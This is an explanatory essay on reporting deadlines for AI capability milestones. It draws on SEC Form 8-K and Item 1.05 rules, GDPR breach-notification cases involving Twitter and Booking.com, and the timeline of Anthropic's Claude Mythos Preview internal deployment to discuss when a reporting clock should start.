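# How many days AI developers should have to report a capability milestone

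## What a reporting window is and why one is proposed for AI capabilities

A reporting window is the time a rule allows between when a duty to report begins and when the report is due. Securities law, data-protection law, and the safety rules for aircraft and nuclear plants all have such windows. Since 2024, several people who work on AI policy have proposed one for artificial intelligence. A company that builds a very capable AI model would have to tell the government or the public soon after the model gains a dangerous or otherwise important ability, even if nobody outside the company can use the model yet. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without such reports, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. It is harder to decide how many days the company should have to report.

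### Models, thresholds and tests

The proposals concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so regulators have set thresholds for the amount of computation used in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives two such thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, set its reporting thresholds at 10^26. A count of operations suits a deadline because a developer can estimate in advance when a training run will pass the threshold, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

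Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to define a capability threshold as a "prespecified level of AI capability" that, once reached, signals more risk under the existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes that definition and some of the thresholds, such as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Such a level is a capability milestone when a rule requires the developer to report that a model has reached it. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which concerns a government-run project, argues for setting reporting thresholds below the point at which risk becomes unacceptable. The same reasoning applies to private companies, because a warning is more useful before the danger arises than during it.

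Developers measure a model's capabilities through evaluations, which are tests or studies of what it can do. The results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will score badly on a biology test even if it could answer the questions. For this reason, Anthropic ran some of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, on a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. In one of those tests, a trial, people worked on a virology protocol with the model's help, while comparison groups had an older model or no model.

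Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development by counting a model as deployed once it performs tasks for staff, even if no customer ever sees it. Such a model often has fewer restrictions than the version on sale and more access, for instance to the company's private code or the machines that train the next model.

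### The four parts of a deadline rule

Any reporting-window rule specifies what kind of event or finding triggers the duty to report, when the clock starts, how long the developer has, and what the report must contain. Public debate tends to focus on the length of the window, which is the easiest part to compare and often the least informative.

A lease might require the tenant to report any water leak within three days. Suppose a pipe behind the kitchen wall begins to drip on 1 March. On the 10th the tenant notices a damp patch, suspects condensation and calls a plumber, who opens the wall on the 14th and finds the leak. If the three days run from the start of the leak, the deadline is 4 March, before anyone could have known about it. If they run from when the tenant notices the damp patch, the deadline is the 13th, and the tenant has to report before knowing whether there is a leak. If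 they run from the plumber's finding, the deadline is the 17th. The same three-day rule can therefore give deadlines thirteen days apart. Counting from the plumber's finding also lets the tenant postpone the deadline by waiting to call the plumber.

The required content of a report also affects how short the window can be. Someone who finds a damp patch in the kitchen can report a possible leak that day, but can't report the cause and the cost of repair until a plumber has looked at it. A rule can therefore combine a short window with a thorough report only by splitting the report into stages, with a brief notice first and the details later.

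### Why public release is a poor trigger

Public release is the most convenient trigger for an AI reporting duty. Outsiders can see when it happens, and developers already publish a system card at release that describes the model's tests and known risks. Ryan Greenblatt argued against relying on release as the trigger in *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides* (August 2025).

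Greenblatt's objection is partly practical, since companies rush to release and staff who must finish a document before a launch will finish it quickly and badly. His main objection is that he thinks most of the risk from AI comes from internal use. By the time of release, the company has probably been using the model internally for a while, and a thief could already have stolen it. A duty that begins at release also encourages people to treat everything before release as safe. And it gives regulators no power over a model that the company never releases, which matters most if that model is far ahead of anything on the market. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made a similar case in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, arguing that a test before release does nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or internal use.

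Kwon and Casper trace the habit to product regulation, where a product is developed, then sold, and the danger comes from customers' use. They find it in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US federal bill whose enforcement provisions apply to a system only once its developer releases it externally. They also point out that an internal system has no natural equivalent of a launch, because it changes continuously through further training and new connections to other software.

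Greenblatt prefers quarterly reports to reports triggered by crossing a threshold. He would add a duty to cover internal models that are well ahead of the public ones, and he would let companies delay disclosure. He finds threshold-based reports insufficient for now because companies' thresholds are too coarse and good ones are hard to define in advance. This objection is fair, since with only two or three widely spaced thresholds in each field, a model could improve a great deal without triggering a report. But it is an argument for more and better milestones, or for periodic reports alongside them, and it leaves open how fast a company should report a milestone it has reached.

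### Six weeks of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before the public heard of it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the company held a 24-hour internal review, its first of this kind, after the model showed signs of unusual strength during training. Anthropic then opened an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. In testing, the model had shown that it could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

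Anthropic then gave the model to a limited group of partners for defensive security work, without a general release. A reporting duty that began at general release would have required no report in April, while one that began at first internal use, with a 30-day window, would have required a report by late March, about twelve days before the announcement.

Six weeks may not be typical. Delaney and colleagues estimate that OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for roughly six months before releasing it in 2023. For GPT-5, they cite three weeks of testing by outside contractors but acknowledge that internal testing may have lasted longer. They also expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would help competitors. If they are right, the internal period could lengthen for the models that a government would most want to know about.

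Anthropic already had its own deadline for such cases, and it shows how much depends on when the clock starts. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, allowed 30 days to publish a discussion of any internal model that could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. The 30 days ran from "determining" that a model met this description, but the policy set no date by which Anthropic had to decide. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required by their RSP*, a critical post, worked through the dates for Mythos Preview. If Anthropic made the determination on 24 February, the discussion was due in late March, and its publication on 7 April was late. If Anthropic made the determination on 9 March or later, the discussion was on time. It was also debatable whether the clause covered Mythos Preview, because Anthropic rated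 one relevant risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The post leaves open whether Anthropic missed the deadline.

The post says more confidently that Anthropic broke a separate commitment to publish the same kind of discussion upon "public" deployment. Some partners had used the model for several weeks before 7 April, and the policy did not define "public". A reporting rule triggered by release therefore needs to define release, even though the date may seem obvious.

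### The 2024 proposal for disclosure of capabilities

The idea that AI companies should promptly report internal capabilities owes much to two people who disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Dean W. Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, had criticised the bill, while Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, had supported it. In October 2024 they proposed four measures that both could accept, in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). One was disclosing "in-development capabilities". The others were publishing the goals that a company trains its models towards, publishing its reasons for thinking a model safe, and protecting whistleblowers.

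Under that measure, a developer tells the public when it "first observes" that a model has reached a novel and major capability, as judged by the developer's own safety plan. The federal AI Safety Institute could pass the news on, in which case the company could stay anonymous. The company discloses that it has attained the capability, but not how. Ball and Kokotajlo meant the measure to work either as law or as a voluntary commitment. Their main worry was that systems with world-changing abilities could be known only to the companies and perhaps a few senior officials.

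The essay gives no number of days for reporting, only the word "when". Ball gave no number either when he summarised the measure on a podcast, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Using the example of Anthropic moving from one of its safety levels to the next, he said the disclosure, now to the US government as well as the public, would come when the company sees this for the first time and is "really convinced of it". Those are two different moments, separated by the time the company spends checking the result. It is also unclear whose observation counts, since a test engineer may see a striking score long before the executive who has to sign the report does.

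A company has reasons to stay unconvinced. Kokotajlo argued in the same interview that people racing to market tend to reason their way to conclusions that suit them, and he expected them to underestimate risks as a result. Both men looked to whistleblowers to keep companies honest, though Ball called this a bet on the integrity of a few hundred key employees. A fixed deadline would improve that bet, because an employee can show that a company missed a deadline much more easily than that it was slow to decide. Later proposals have set deadlines, including seven days in one bill and four business days in a policy blueprint.

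### Milestones and incidents

Deadlines from existing rules on incidents are hard to apply to capability milestones. US frontier AI laws already oblige developers to report "critical safety incidents", a category of harmful or dangerous events. An incident happens at a particular time, even if nobody notices until later. If someone copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company, investigators can usually hope to find the hour in a log. A capability milestone is instead inferred from tests, and there may be no visible event to date it by, because the model may have had the ability since some point in training. For example, better elicitation in May can reveal something the model could already do in February.

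A rule could start the reporting window at any of several steps in the procedure Anthropic describes. Its staff test snapshots of a model from different points in training, and gather evidence from automated tests, human trials and outside experts. Specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. The evidence does not always point one way. Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of many objectively marked tests, so Anthropic relied more on trends and its staff's impressions. The company concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but held that conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

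Developers may never know for certain whether a model has crossed some thresholds. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it is "hard to be confident" whether a model passes this threshold, and applied strong protections to Mythos Preview regardless. This is sensible as a safety measure, but Anthropic also explains that once the protections are in place, it may do a less detailed analysis of whether a model crossed the threshold, because less depends on the answer. If the reporting window opens only after a formal finding, it could then open very late or never.

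## Four business days for securities filings on Form 8-K

US securities law has long had to deal with findings that a company can be slow to make. A publicly traded company must report certain important events on Form 8-K, usually within four business days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) publishes these short filings on its website. People who write AI policy have taken an interest in Form 8-K, and one of their blueprints adapts it to AI research.

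### Current reports beside periodic ones

Form 8-K is a current report, due soon after an event, whereas annual and quarterly reports are due on fixed dates. In 2002 the SEC allowed companies 90 days after the financial year ended to file an annual report and 45 days after a quarter ended to file a quarterly one. The smallest companies still have those deadlines, while the largest now have 60 days for annual reports and 40 for quarterly ones.

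Suppose a small company signed a contract on Monday 5 January 2026, and the contract would double its revenue. The company would have to report it on Form 8-K by Friday 9 January. If the company could wait until its quarterly report, investors might not learn of the contract until 15 May.

Before 2004, Form 8-K covered only nine kinds of event. In *Additional Form 8-K Disclosure Requirements and Acceleration of Filing Date* (2004), which set the present deadline, the SEC explained that this short list had let companies hold back many significant events until the next periodic report. Investors often traded shares in the meantime without the news. The 2004 rule added eight kinds of event and moved two more, in part, from the periodic reports.

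The gap between periodic reports may soon grow. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one semiannual report in place of three quarterly ones, and A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) expects final rules on some of the agency's proposals in early 2027. Companies that did so would not have to publish quarterly results, though they could still do it on Form 8-K, as Mondaq's *The New SEC Agenda* (2026) points out. If an event in January was not on Form 8-K's list of reportable events, a company could then leave it out of its filings until the summer.

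Greenblatt prefers quarterly reports from AI developers to reports triggered by a threshold. Securities law has both periodic reports and current reports, which are triggered by events. Current reports matter more when periodic reports are further apart.

### Where the four days came from

The SEC created Form 8-K in 1936. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) traces how its deadline shrank. At first, a company could file up to ten days after the end of the month in which an event happened, so it had about forty days for an event on the 1st and ten for one on the 31st. In 1977 the SEC changed the deadline to five business days after the event. By 2002 the limit was five business days for some events and 15 calendar days for others.

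In June 2002, after the accounting scandal at Enron, the SEC proposed giving companies two business days to file Form 8-K. Under the proposal, a company that needed longer could get two more business days automatically by filing a notice called Form 12b-25. Six weeks later Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 409 requires public companies to disclose material changes in their finances or operations "on a rapid and current basis", as the SEC decides by rule. The section sets no deadline in days, although another section gave company insiders two business days to report their own trades in the company's shares.

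The SEC proposed a deadline of two business days, with two more available on request, and received about 85 letters on the proposal. Some supported two days and others asked for as many as ten. Several objected that the extension would complicate filing and that a notice of lateness would mean little once many companies used it. The SEC dropped the extension and gave every company the full four business days from the start.

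The SEC settled on four business days as a compromise that answered the complaints about time and made filing simpler. It cited no measurement of how long a company needs to establish the facts. A lawmaker who copies the number into an AI bill would therefore need some other reason to think it suits a capability evaluation.

The agency also made the reports easier to write. It had proposed requiring management to analyse how some events would affect the company, but dropped this after companies objected. Within four business days, a company can usually state a contract's date, parties and main terms, but it will struggle to estimate the effect on its profits. The deadline is therefore practical because the report is short, and an AI rule with the same deadline would be much harder to meet if it required a full safety analysis.

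### Counting in business days

The day of the event does not count toward the four business days. In the SEC's 2004 example, a company with a reportable event on a Wednesday would normally have to file by the following Tuesday.

A holiday delays the deadline. If the event falls on Wednesday 25 November 2026, the next day is Thanksgiving and does not count. Friday the 27th is the first business day because the SEC is open, even though many offices are shut. The weekend does not count either, so the company must file by the fourth business day, Wednesday 2 December, a week after the event.

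Under the form's instructions, if an event falls on a weekend or holiday, the next day the SEC is open counts as the first business day. A report of an event on Thanksgiving itself would therefore also be due on 2 December. If there are no holidays, four business days is four calendar days for an event on a Monday and six for an event on any other weekday.

A difference of a day or two rarely matters for a merger agreement, but it could matter more for an AI model in internal use, which can keep working through a holiday weekend while the staff who would report on it are at home. Business days measure how much time those staff have to write the report, but hours or calendar days are a better measure of how long the model has been in use without the government knowing.

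### What starts the clock

Most events on the list have an obvious date, such as the day a company signs an agreement, enters bankruptcy or receives a notice from the stock exchange that it no longer meets the listing rules. The SEC dropped some events that lacked one. For example, it had proposed requiring a report whenever a company lost a customer or a large part of a customer's business, but abandoned the idea partly because orders can dwindle over months, with no clear date for the loss.

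The SEC also decided not to require reports of letters of intent, in which two companies say they hope to reach a deal but don't bind themselves to one. Several companies had told the agency they signed many such letters and completed few of the deals. Others warned that disclosure could lead to market speculation and put the disclosing company at a competitive disadvantage. The SEC required reports only of binding agreements, so investors learn about deals later but see fewer reports of deals that are never completed.

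A capability milestone may have no single date, which makes it more like a customer gradually buying less than like a signed contract. The SEC did find a way to cover two gradual events, a plan to close operations or lay off staff at a material cost (Item 2.05) and a large fall in the value of an asset (Item 2.06). Commenters objected that closures and layoffs unfold over time and that a company could not fix the exact date of the trigger. The SEC responded by starting the clock when the board, a board committee or an authorised officer commits to the plan or concludes that the company must record the loss. It considered that date "sufficiently precise".

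A company may commit to closing a factory before it knows the cost. It must still file within four business days of the decision, without the estimate, and then amend the filing within four business days of making one. This staged reporting lets the SEC keep a short deadline even when the cost takes longer to calculate.

The SEC softened the penalty for missing the deadline on seven items because they may force managers to judge quickly whether an event is important enough to report, or whether it has triggered a duty at all. Failing to file one of these items on time does not by itself violate Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud. The company also keeps its right to use a shorter form when it sells new shares, which it would lose for a year if it were late on most other items.

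This safe harbour ends when the next periodic report is due, and the company must include the missing information in that report. The SEC can still act against the late filing, and false or misleading statements in a filing get no protection. A similar arrangement makes sense for AI, where a developer might honestly misjudge an ambiguous evaluation. The rule could excuse a late report in that case without protecting a dishonest one.

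### Item 1.05 and cyber incidents

Item 1.05, which covers material cybersecurity incidents, is the closest parallel on Form 8-K to a capability milestone. The SEC had issued guidance on cyber disclosure in 2011 and 2018, but its staff found that companies gave very different amounts of detail about the cause, scope and effect of incidents, and it cited evidence that companies might be underreporting them (SEC, 2023). The commissioners adopted the rule by three votes to two on 26 July 2023, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Adopts Mandatory Cybersecurity Disclosure Framework for Public Companies*, and most companies had to comply from 18 December 2023.

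The four business days start when the company concludes that the incident is material, not when the break-in happens or is discovered. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Suppose a company's engineers discover an intruder in its network on Monday 2 November 2026. They spend two weeks finding out which files the intruder copied, and on Thursday 19 November a committee of executives concludes that the incident is material. The company must file by Wednesday 25 November, 23 days after the discovery. If the four days ran from discovery, the deadline would be Friday 6 November, while the engineers were still investigating.

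The instructions to Item 1.05 require a company to decide whether an incident is material "without unreasonable delay after discovery of the incident". The SEC had first proposed "as soon as reasonably practicable" but relaxed the wording after companies said they would feel pressured to decide before they knew enough. Examples the SEC gave of unreasonable delay include postponing a committee meeting beyond the time it normally takes to gather the members, and rewriting internal procedures to allow more time. Both examples use the company's usual practice as the standard, so they work only if the company has an established practice.

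The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material effects or likely effects on the company. If the company doesn't yet know some of this, it must say so and file an amendment within four business days of finding out. In the example, if the company works out the cost of lost sales on Wednesday 9 December, it must file the amendment by Tuesday 15 December. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Adopts Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules for Public Companies* lists this requirement among the SEC's changes to its proposal, which would have left such updates to the periodic reports.

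A filing can also give the attacker information, so the instructions let a company omit technical details that would hinder its response. The US Attorney General can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and a second can add 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a final delay can add another 60, but only on national security grounds. With all three delays, the company in the example could file as late as 25 March 2027.

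The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* predicts that such delays will be rare and argues that the rule will still alert attackers to security holes that companies have not yet fixed. This criticism applies to public disclosure, so a confidential report to a government agency would avoid most of the problem. Such a report might be the safer first step for an AI model with dangerous abilities.

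Item 1.05 also has the limited safe harbour from the fraud rule, for the same reason as the seven items of 2004. Stinson's *SEC Adopts Rules on Cybersecurity Risk Management, Strategy, Governance, and Incident Disclosure* explains that one attack on several companies may become reportable at different times for different companies, and for some not at all. Two AI developers with nearly identical models could likewise report months apart if each used its own thresholds and decision process.

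### Filing before the finding

After the rule took effect, some companies filed earlier than the SEC wanted. In January 2024, Microsoft reported an intrusion by state-backed hackers under Item 1.05 while stating that it had not yet determined whether the incident was likely to have a material effect on its finances. Filing early can protect a company from accusations of delay and earn it credit for openness.

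In May 2024 Erik Gerding, then director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, published a statement about companies using Item 1.05, "Material Cybersecurity Incidents", to report incidents that were immaterial or whose materiality was still undecided. He worried that investors would no longer be able to tell which incidents were material. He encouraged companies to report such incidents under Item 8.01, which is for other events that a company chooses to disclose. If a company later found the incident material, it would still have to file under Item 1.05 within four business days of that finding. Gerding added that he did not want to discourage voluntary reports.

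The same confusion could arise with AI. Anthropic put strong protections on Mythos Preview without being sure the model had crossed the company's threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A report of such a precaution would be useful to officials, but it should look different from a report of a confirmed milestone. Separate headings on the form would solve the problem with little extra work.

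Banking trade groups petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to repeal Item 1.05, but the item appears to have been in force and unchanged in November 2026. The SEC's 2026 proposals dealt with matters such as executive pay, categories of company and the sale of new shares. More proposals may follow. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), SEC Chair Paul Atkins asked the public how to cut immaterial disclosures from Regulation S-K, the agency's main set of disclosure requirements outside the financial statements. In *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026), Holland & Knight expects later proposals on the regulation's business, risk and governance requirements.

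Atkins wants materiality to investors to be the only standard for disclosure, according to A&O Shearman. That standard would be a poor trigger for reporting capability milestones even if every AI developer were publicly traded. A model's ability to help someone make a pathogen might have no visible effect on next year's revenue, while a modest improvement in its coding might have a large one. An AI rule can use Form 8-K's four-business-day deadline, but it needs a different trigger.

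### Insider trading inside the window

During the four days, company insiders know something that most investors don't. Cohen and colleagues studied whether insiders make money from it. Directors and officers must report their own share trades on another SEC form, so the researchers could match the dates of those trades with those of events and filings. They found 15,419 Forms 8-K for which insiders had traded between the event and its disclosure.

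The average abnormal return, which is the part of a gain that general market movements don't explain, was 0.42 per cent per trade. When insiders bought their company's shares on the open market, the average was 1.63 per cent, or $1,630 on a purchase of $100,000. Insiders seldom make such purchases because their pay and savings already depend on the company.

Insiders always know a great deal about their companies, so they might trade well even without an upcoming filing. To separate the two explanations, the researchers looked at new agreements with customers and suppliers, which are usually good news. A person with no other inside knowledge who bought shares on the day of the agreement and held them until its disclosure would have earned an abnormal return of 35.4 basis points. Insiders were also over 20 per cent more likely to buy on the open market in that interval than at other times.

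This is good evidence that the undisclosed news was worth money, but weaker evidence about how the deadline affects behaviour, as the researchers acknowledge. They could not tell whether insiders delayed filings in order to trade or merely traded because a filing was still days away, and they did not show that the gap caused the profits or that anyone broke the law. Some of the news may also have reached the market before the filing.

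Many companies do not use the four-business-day window at all. The researchers started with more than 160,000 filings over ten years and removed those of little interest to traders. In almost half of the rest, the company filed or issued a press release on the day of the event, according to Friedman Kaplan's *8-K Gap*. So many companies can report events with a clear date much faster than the law requires, though the same may not hold for events that need investigation.

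Robert Jackson, one of the three researchers, later became an SEC commissioner and urged Congress in 2019 to deal with the gap, as Mondaq's *Bills Introduced to Address 8-K Trading Gap* recounts. The bill that followed would have kept the four-day deadline. The version that the National Law Review described would have given the SEC a year to write rules requiring companies to adopt policies against insider trades during the gap. Members of Congress reintroduced the bill in July 2021, but it did not become law.

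The idea behind the bill could also apply to AI. If developers need a few weeks to confirm a result, a rule could limit what they do with the model in the meantime, for example by barring them from giving more staff access to it. The reporting deadline could then be later with less added risk.

### Who controls the start

Starting the reporting period at a formal determination gives a company time to confirm what it has found, but also lets it influence when the period starts. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the incentive with a contract. If the company must disclose the contract at the moment the manager signs it, a manager who wants to trade on the news can put off signing. If the deadline is a month after signing, the manager has little reason to change the date but has a month in which to trade.

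A company that puts off signing a contract may lose the deal. It has much less to lose by putting off a finding about its own cyber incident, and the same is true of a developer putting off a finding about its own AI model. The developer decides when to run its evaluations, how much effort to put into elicitation and when the responsible executive considers the results. The model stays just as useful to its staff during the delay. Anthropic's former 30-day rule for internal models was fully open to this kind of delay.

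The ban on unreasonable delay strengthens Item 1.05, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether companies comply. The SEC's original proposal would have required a company to disclose when it had discovered the incident. The final rule requires only the material aspects of the timing, so a filing need not show how long the company took to decide that the incident was material. The trading study doesn't show this either, since it was finished eight years before Item 1.05 existed and measured delay from events that already had dates. An AI rule could let regulators see which developers were slow by requiring every report to give the date of the first result that suggested a milestone and the date of the determination.

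Under Item 4.02 of Form 8-K, a company must report that investors should no longer rely on its past accounts. The reporting window can start when the company reaches that conclusion itself or when its outside accountant notifies it of the problem, so the company does not always control the start date. The limited safe harbour covers only the first case, presumably because a company that has received such a notice has little left to judge. An outside evaluator of an AI model could play the accountant's role. Its written notice that the model appears to have crossed a threshold would start the reporting window on a date the developer could not postpone.

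## Seventy-two hours for data breaches and cyber incidents

Companies that hold personal data in the European Union have a shorter reporting period than companies listed in the United States, and less control over when it begins. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives them 72 hours to report a data breach after becoming "aware" of it. Regulators have spent years working out what "aware" means, and two of them have fined well-known companies for interpreting it too loosely.

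### What Article 33 requires

Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, to notify its national regulator of a breach "without undue delay and, where feasible, not later than 72 hours" after becoming aware of it. The 72 hours are an outer limit, so a controller that has all the facts on the first day but waits until the third to report them may still be late.

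A breach includes the loss or corruption of data as well as its theft. The controller can leave a breach unreported only if it is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gives two examples in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). If a hospital loses access to patients' records for a few hours, it may have to cancel operations, which is a risk to people. If a power cut stops a media company from sending its newsletter, the company probably doesn't have to report it.

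Under this wording, a controller that is unsure about the risk has to report. An AI rule with the same wording would require a report unless a model is unlikely to have crossed a threshold, which would probably cover an uncertain case such as Mythos Preview and biological weapons. A rule that required reports only for models likely to have crossed the threshold might not cover that case.

The words "where feasible" allow a controller to miss the deadline, but it must then give the regulator its reasons. The controller doesn't have to apply for more time in advance, whereas companies would have had to under the extension that the SEC proposed and dropped in 2004. This gives controllers more time when an investigation runs long for honest reasons, and it gives the regulator a written explanation to check.

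The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and what the controller is doing about it. Where possible, it should also give the approximate number of people and records affected. Few companies know all of this within three days, so Article 33 lets them supply the information in phases. If the investigation later shows that no breach occurred, the controller can tell the regulator, and under the guidelines there is no penalty for having reported it.

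Controllers must also keep a record of every breach, including those they decide not to report, so that the regulator can check their decisions. An AI rule could require a similar record of evaluation results that came close to a threshold. Without one, a regulator would see only the results that a developer chose to treat as milestones.

### When a controller is "aware"

The EDPB considers a controller aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first alert, such as a customer's complaint or a network alarm, the controller may carry out a "short period of investigation" to find out whether there has been a breach. The 72 hours do not run during this investigation.

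The EDPB sets no maximum length for the investigation, but it expects the controller to begin as soon as possible and, except in unusual cases, to finish soon after the alert. If there turns out to have been a breach, a controller that was slow to follow up the alert may be found to have failed to notify, even if it did not know about the breach at the time.

Mauricio Tavares, who responded to the EDPB's public consultation, called "aware" a bit vague in *Comments on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* and queried the word "short". He also asked whether a controller must supply evidence of the date on which it became aware, or whether one line in the report would do. This matters because a regulator that has only the company's word for the date cannot tell whether the company met the deadline.

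In one of the EDPB's easier examples, an employee loses a USB key holding unencrypted customer data. The company may never learn whether a stranger has read the files, but it must report anyway, because losing the data is itself a breach. The company becomes aware of the breach when it realises the key is missing.

An AI rule could deal with uncertain capabilities in a similar way, by defining some milestones as results that a developer can observe, such as a score above a set level on a named test. The developer would know the score even if it never established how much the model would help a real criminal. Such milestones would be crude, and lawmakers would have to replace them as models became too capable for the tests. But they would leave much less room for argument about when the reporting period began.

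The GDPR differs most from Form 8-K in when the company assesses the incident. Item 1.05 gives a company four business days to file after it decides an incident is material, while the GDPR requires it to assess the risk to people during the 72 hours. Wyrick Robbins' *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines*, a law firm's commentary on a companion set of guidelines, warns that companies probably can't gain extra time by completing the risk assessment first.

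In the earlier Item 1.05 example, engineers found an intruder on Monday 2 November 2026 and the Form 8-K was due on the 25th. Suppose the engineers had confirmed on Wednesday the 4th that the intruder had copied the records of customers in France. The company's notice to the data-protection regulator would be due on Saturday 7 November, 18 days before its notice to investors.

For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to report once it was reasonably certain of a result, and to work out what the result meant for public safety afterwards. This is sensible when the two steps are separate, but it works less well if the threshold itself refers to danger, as many developers' thresholds do, because the developer then has to assess the danger before it knows whether it has anything to report.

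### Weekends and holidays

An EDPB footnote on the 72 hours refers readers to a 1971 regulation on how to count time in EU law. That regulation leaves out the hour in which the event happens and includes Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. If a company becomes aware of a breach at 16:20 on Friday 6 November 2026, the 72 hours run from 17:00 that day to 17:00 on Monday 9 November. A deadline in days that ends on a weekend moves to the next working day, but a deadline in hours does not.

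The same regulation adds that any period of two days or more must include at least two working days. Read literally, this would give the company until Tuesday. It is debatable whether the provision applies to a period written in hours, so a careful company will plan for Monday. The drafter of an AI rule could avoid this dispute by stating how weekends count.

Companies have also miscounted the 72 hours. In September 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, then a deputy commissioner at the UK's data-protection regulator, had to remind an audience of businesses that the law did not mean working hours. At eight hours a day, 72 working hours would take nine working days, or almost two weeks, instead of three days.

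### Twitter and the missing name on a ticket

The Irish Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020 for reporting a data breach late and keeping poor records. The breach came from a fault in Twitter's Android app. Some users had restricted their tweets to approved followers, and if they changed their email address, the app could make those tweets public without telling them. The fault dated from late 2014 and affected at least 88,726 people in Europe between September 2017 and January 2019.

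An outside researcher reported the fault through Twitter's bug bounty programme on 26 December 2018. A contractor passed the report to Twitter, Inc., the American parent company, on 29 December. Staff there reviewed it on 2 January 2019, after the holidays. On 3 January the parent company's lawyers decided to treat it as a possible data breach.

Twitter's controller for European users was a separate company in Dublin, and the American parent processed data for it. Twitter's procedure required staff to add the data protection officer to the incident ticket, but on 4 January they forgot. The officer heard about the breach on 7 January, and the Dublin company notified the regulator on 8 January. Twitter argued that the Dublin company had become aware of the breach on 7 January and had reported it within a day.

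The Commission held that the Dublin company should have been aware of the breach by 3 January at the latest, which put the deadline on Sunday the 6th. In its view, a controller must make sure those who process data for it tell it about a breach quickly, and can't use their failure to do so as an excuse. This is stricter than the EDPB's general position that a controller is "in principle" aware once its processor has told it.

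The decision helps to settle whose observation should count under Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal. On the Irish regulator's reasoning, a developer could not delay the start of the reporting window until the executive who signs the report heard of the result, or by having a subsidiary or contractor run the evaluations. But the window would not start as soon as a test engineer first saw a high score. Even in Twitter's case, the regulator counted from the lawyers' assessment rather than the researcher's report eight days earlier.

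### Booking.com and the hotel's complaint

In March 2021, the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined Booking.com €475,000. Criminals had phoned staff at 40 hotels in the United Arab Emirates and tricked them into giving away their login details for Booking.com's system. The criminals accessed the data of 4,109 customers, including the credit-card details of 283 and the security codes for 97 of those cards.

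Booking.com reported the breach on 7 February 2019. It argued that its notice was on time because it had become aware of the breach only a few days earlier, after its security team had investigated. The regulator held that Booking.com knew enough on 13 January, because a hotel had already told it about suspicious contacts with guests. The notice was therefore due on 16 January and arrived 22 days late.

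Booking.com's procedures required staff to pass such reports to the security team immediately, but someone in contact with the hotels did not. The regulator held the company responsible for the delay, even though the security team had acted promptly once the case reached it.

In both cases, the company started the clock when the right department heard the news, and the regulator started it earlier. Both regulators also had dated messages, such as a bug report or a hotel's email. AI evaluations leave dated logs too, but a high score is harder to interpret than a guest's complaint about a fraudulent call. In hindsight, a regulator could easily conclude that a score from February should have alerted the developer, even though it was one odd result among dozens at the time. Developers would have good reason to ask for guidance on which results count as an alert.

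The penalties were light for companies of this size. A controller that fails to notify can face a fine of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Twitter's 2019 revenue was about $3.5 billion, which would put the maximum fine near $70 million. It paid less than 1 per cent of that maximum. The Irish regulator had proposed a smaller fine and raised it after other European regulators objected.

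### Too many notices

The 72 hours start once a company is reasonably certain of a breach, and the rule covers even modest risks, so it produces many reports. The law firm DLA Piper's annual survey of January 2026 found an average of 443 notices a day, or roughly 160,000 a year, across the European countries it covered, up from 363 a day a year earlier. The total can't show whether the increase came from more breaches, better detection or more cautious companies.

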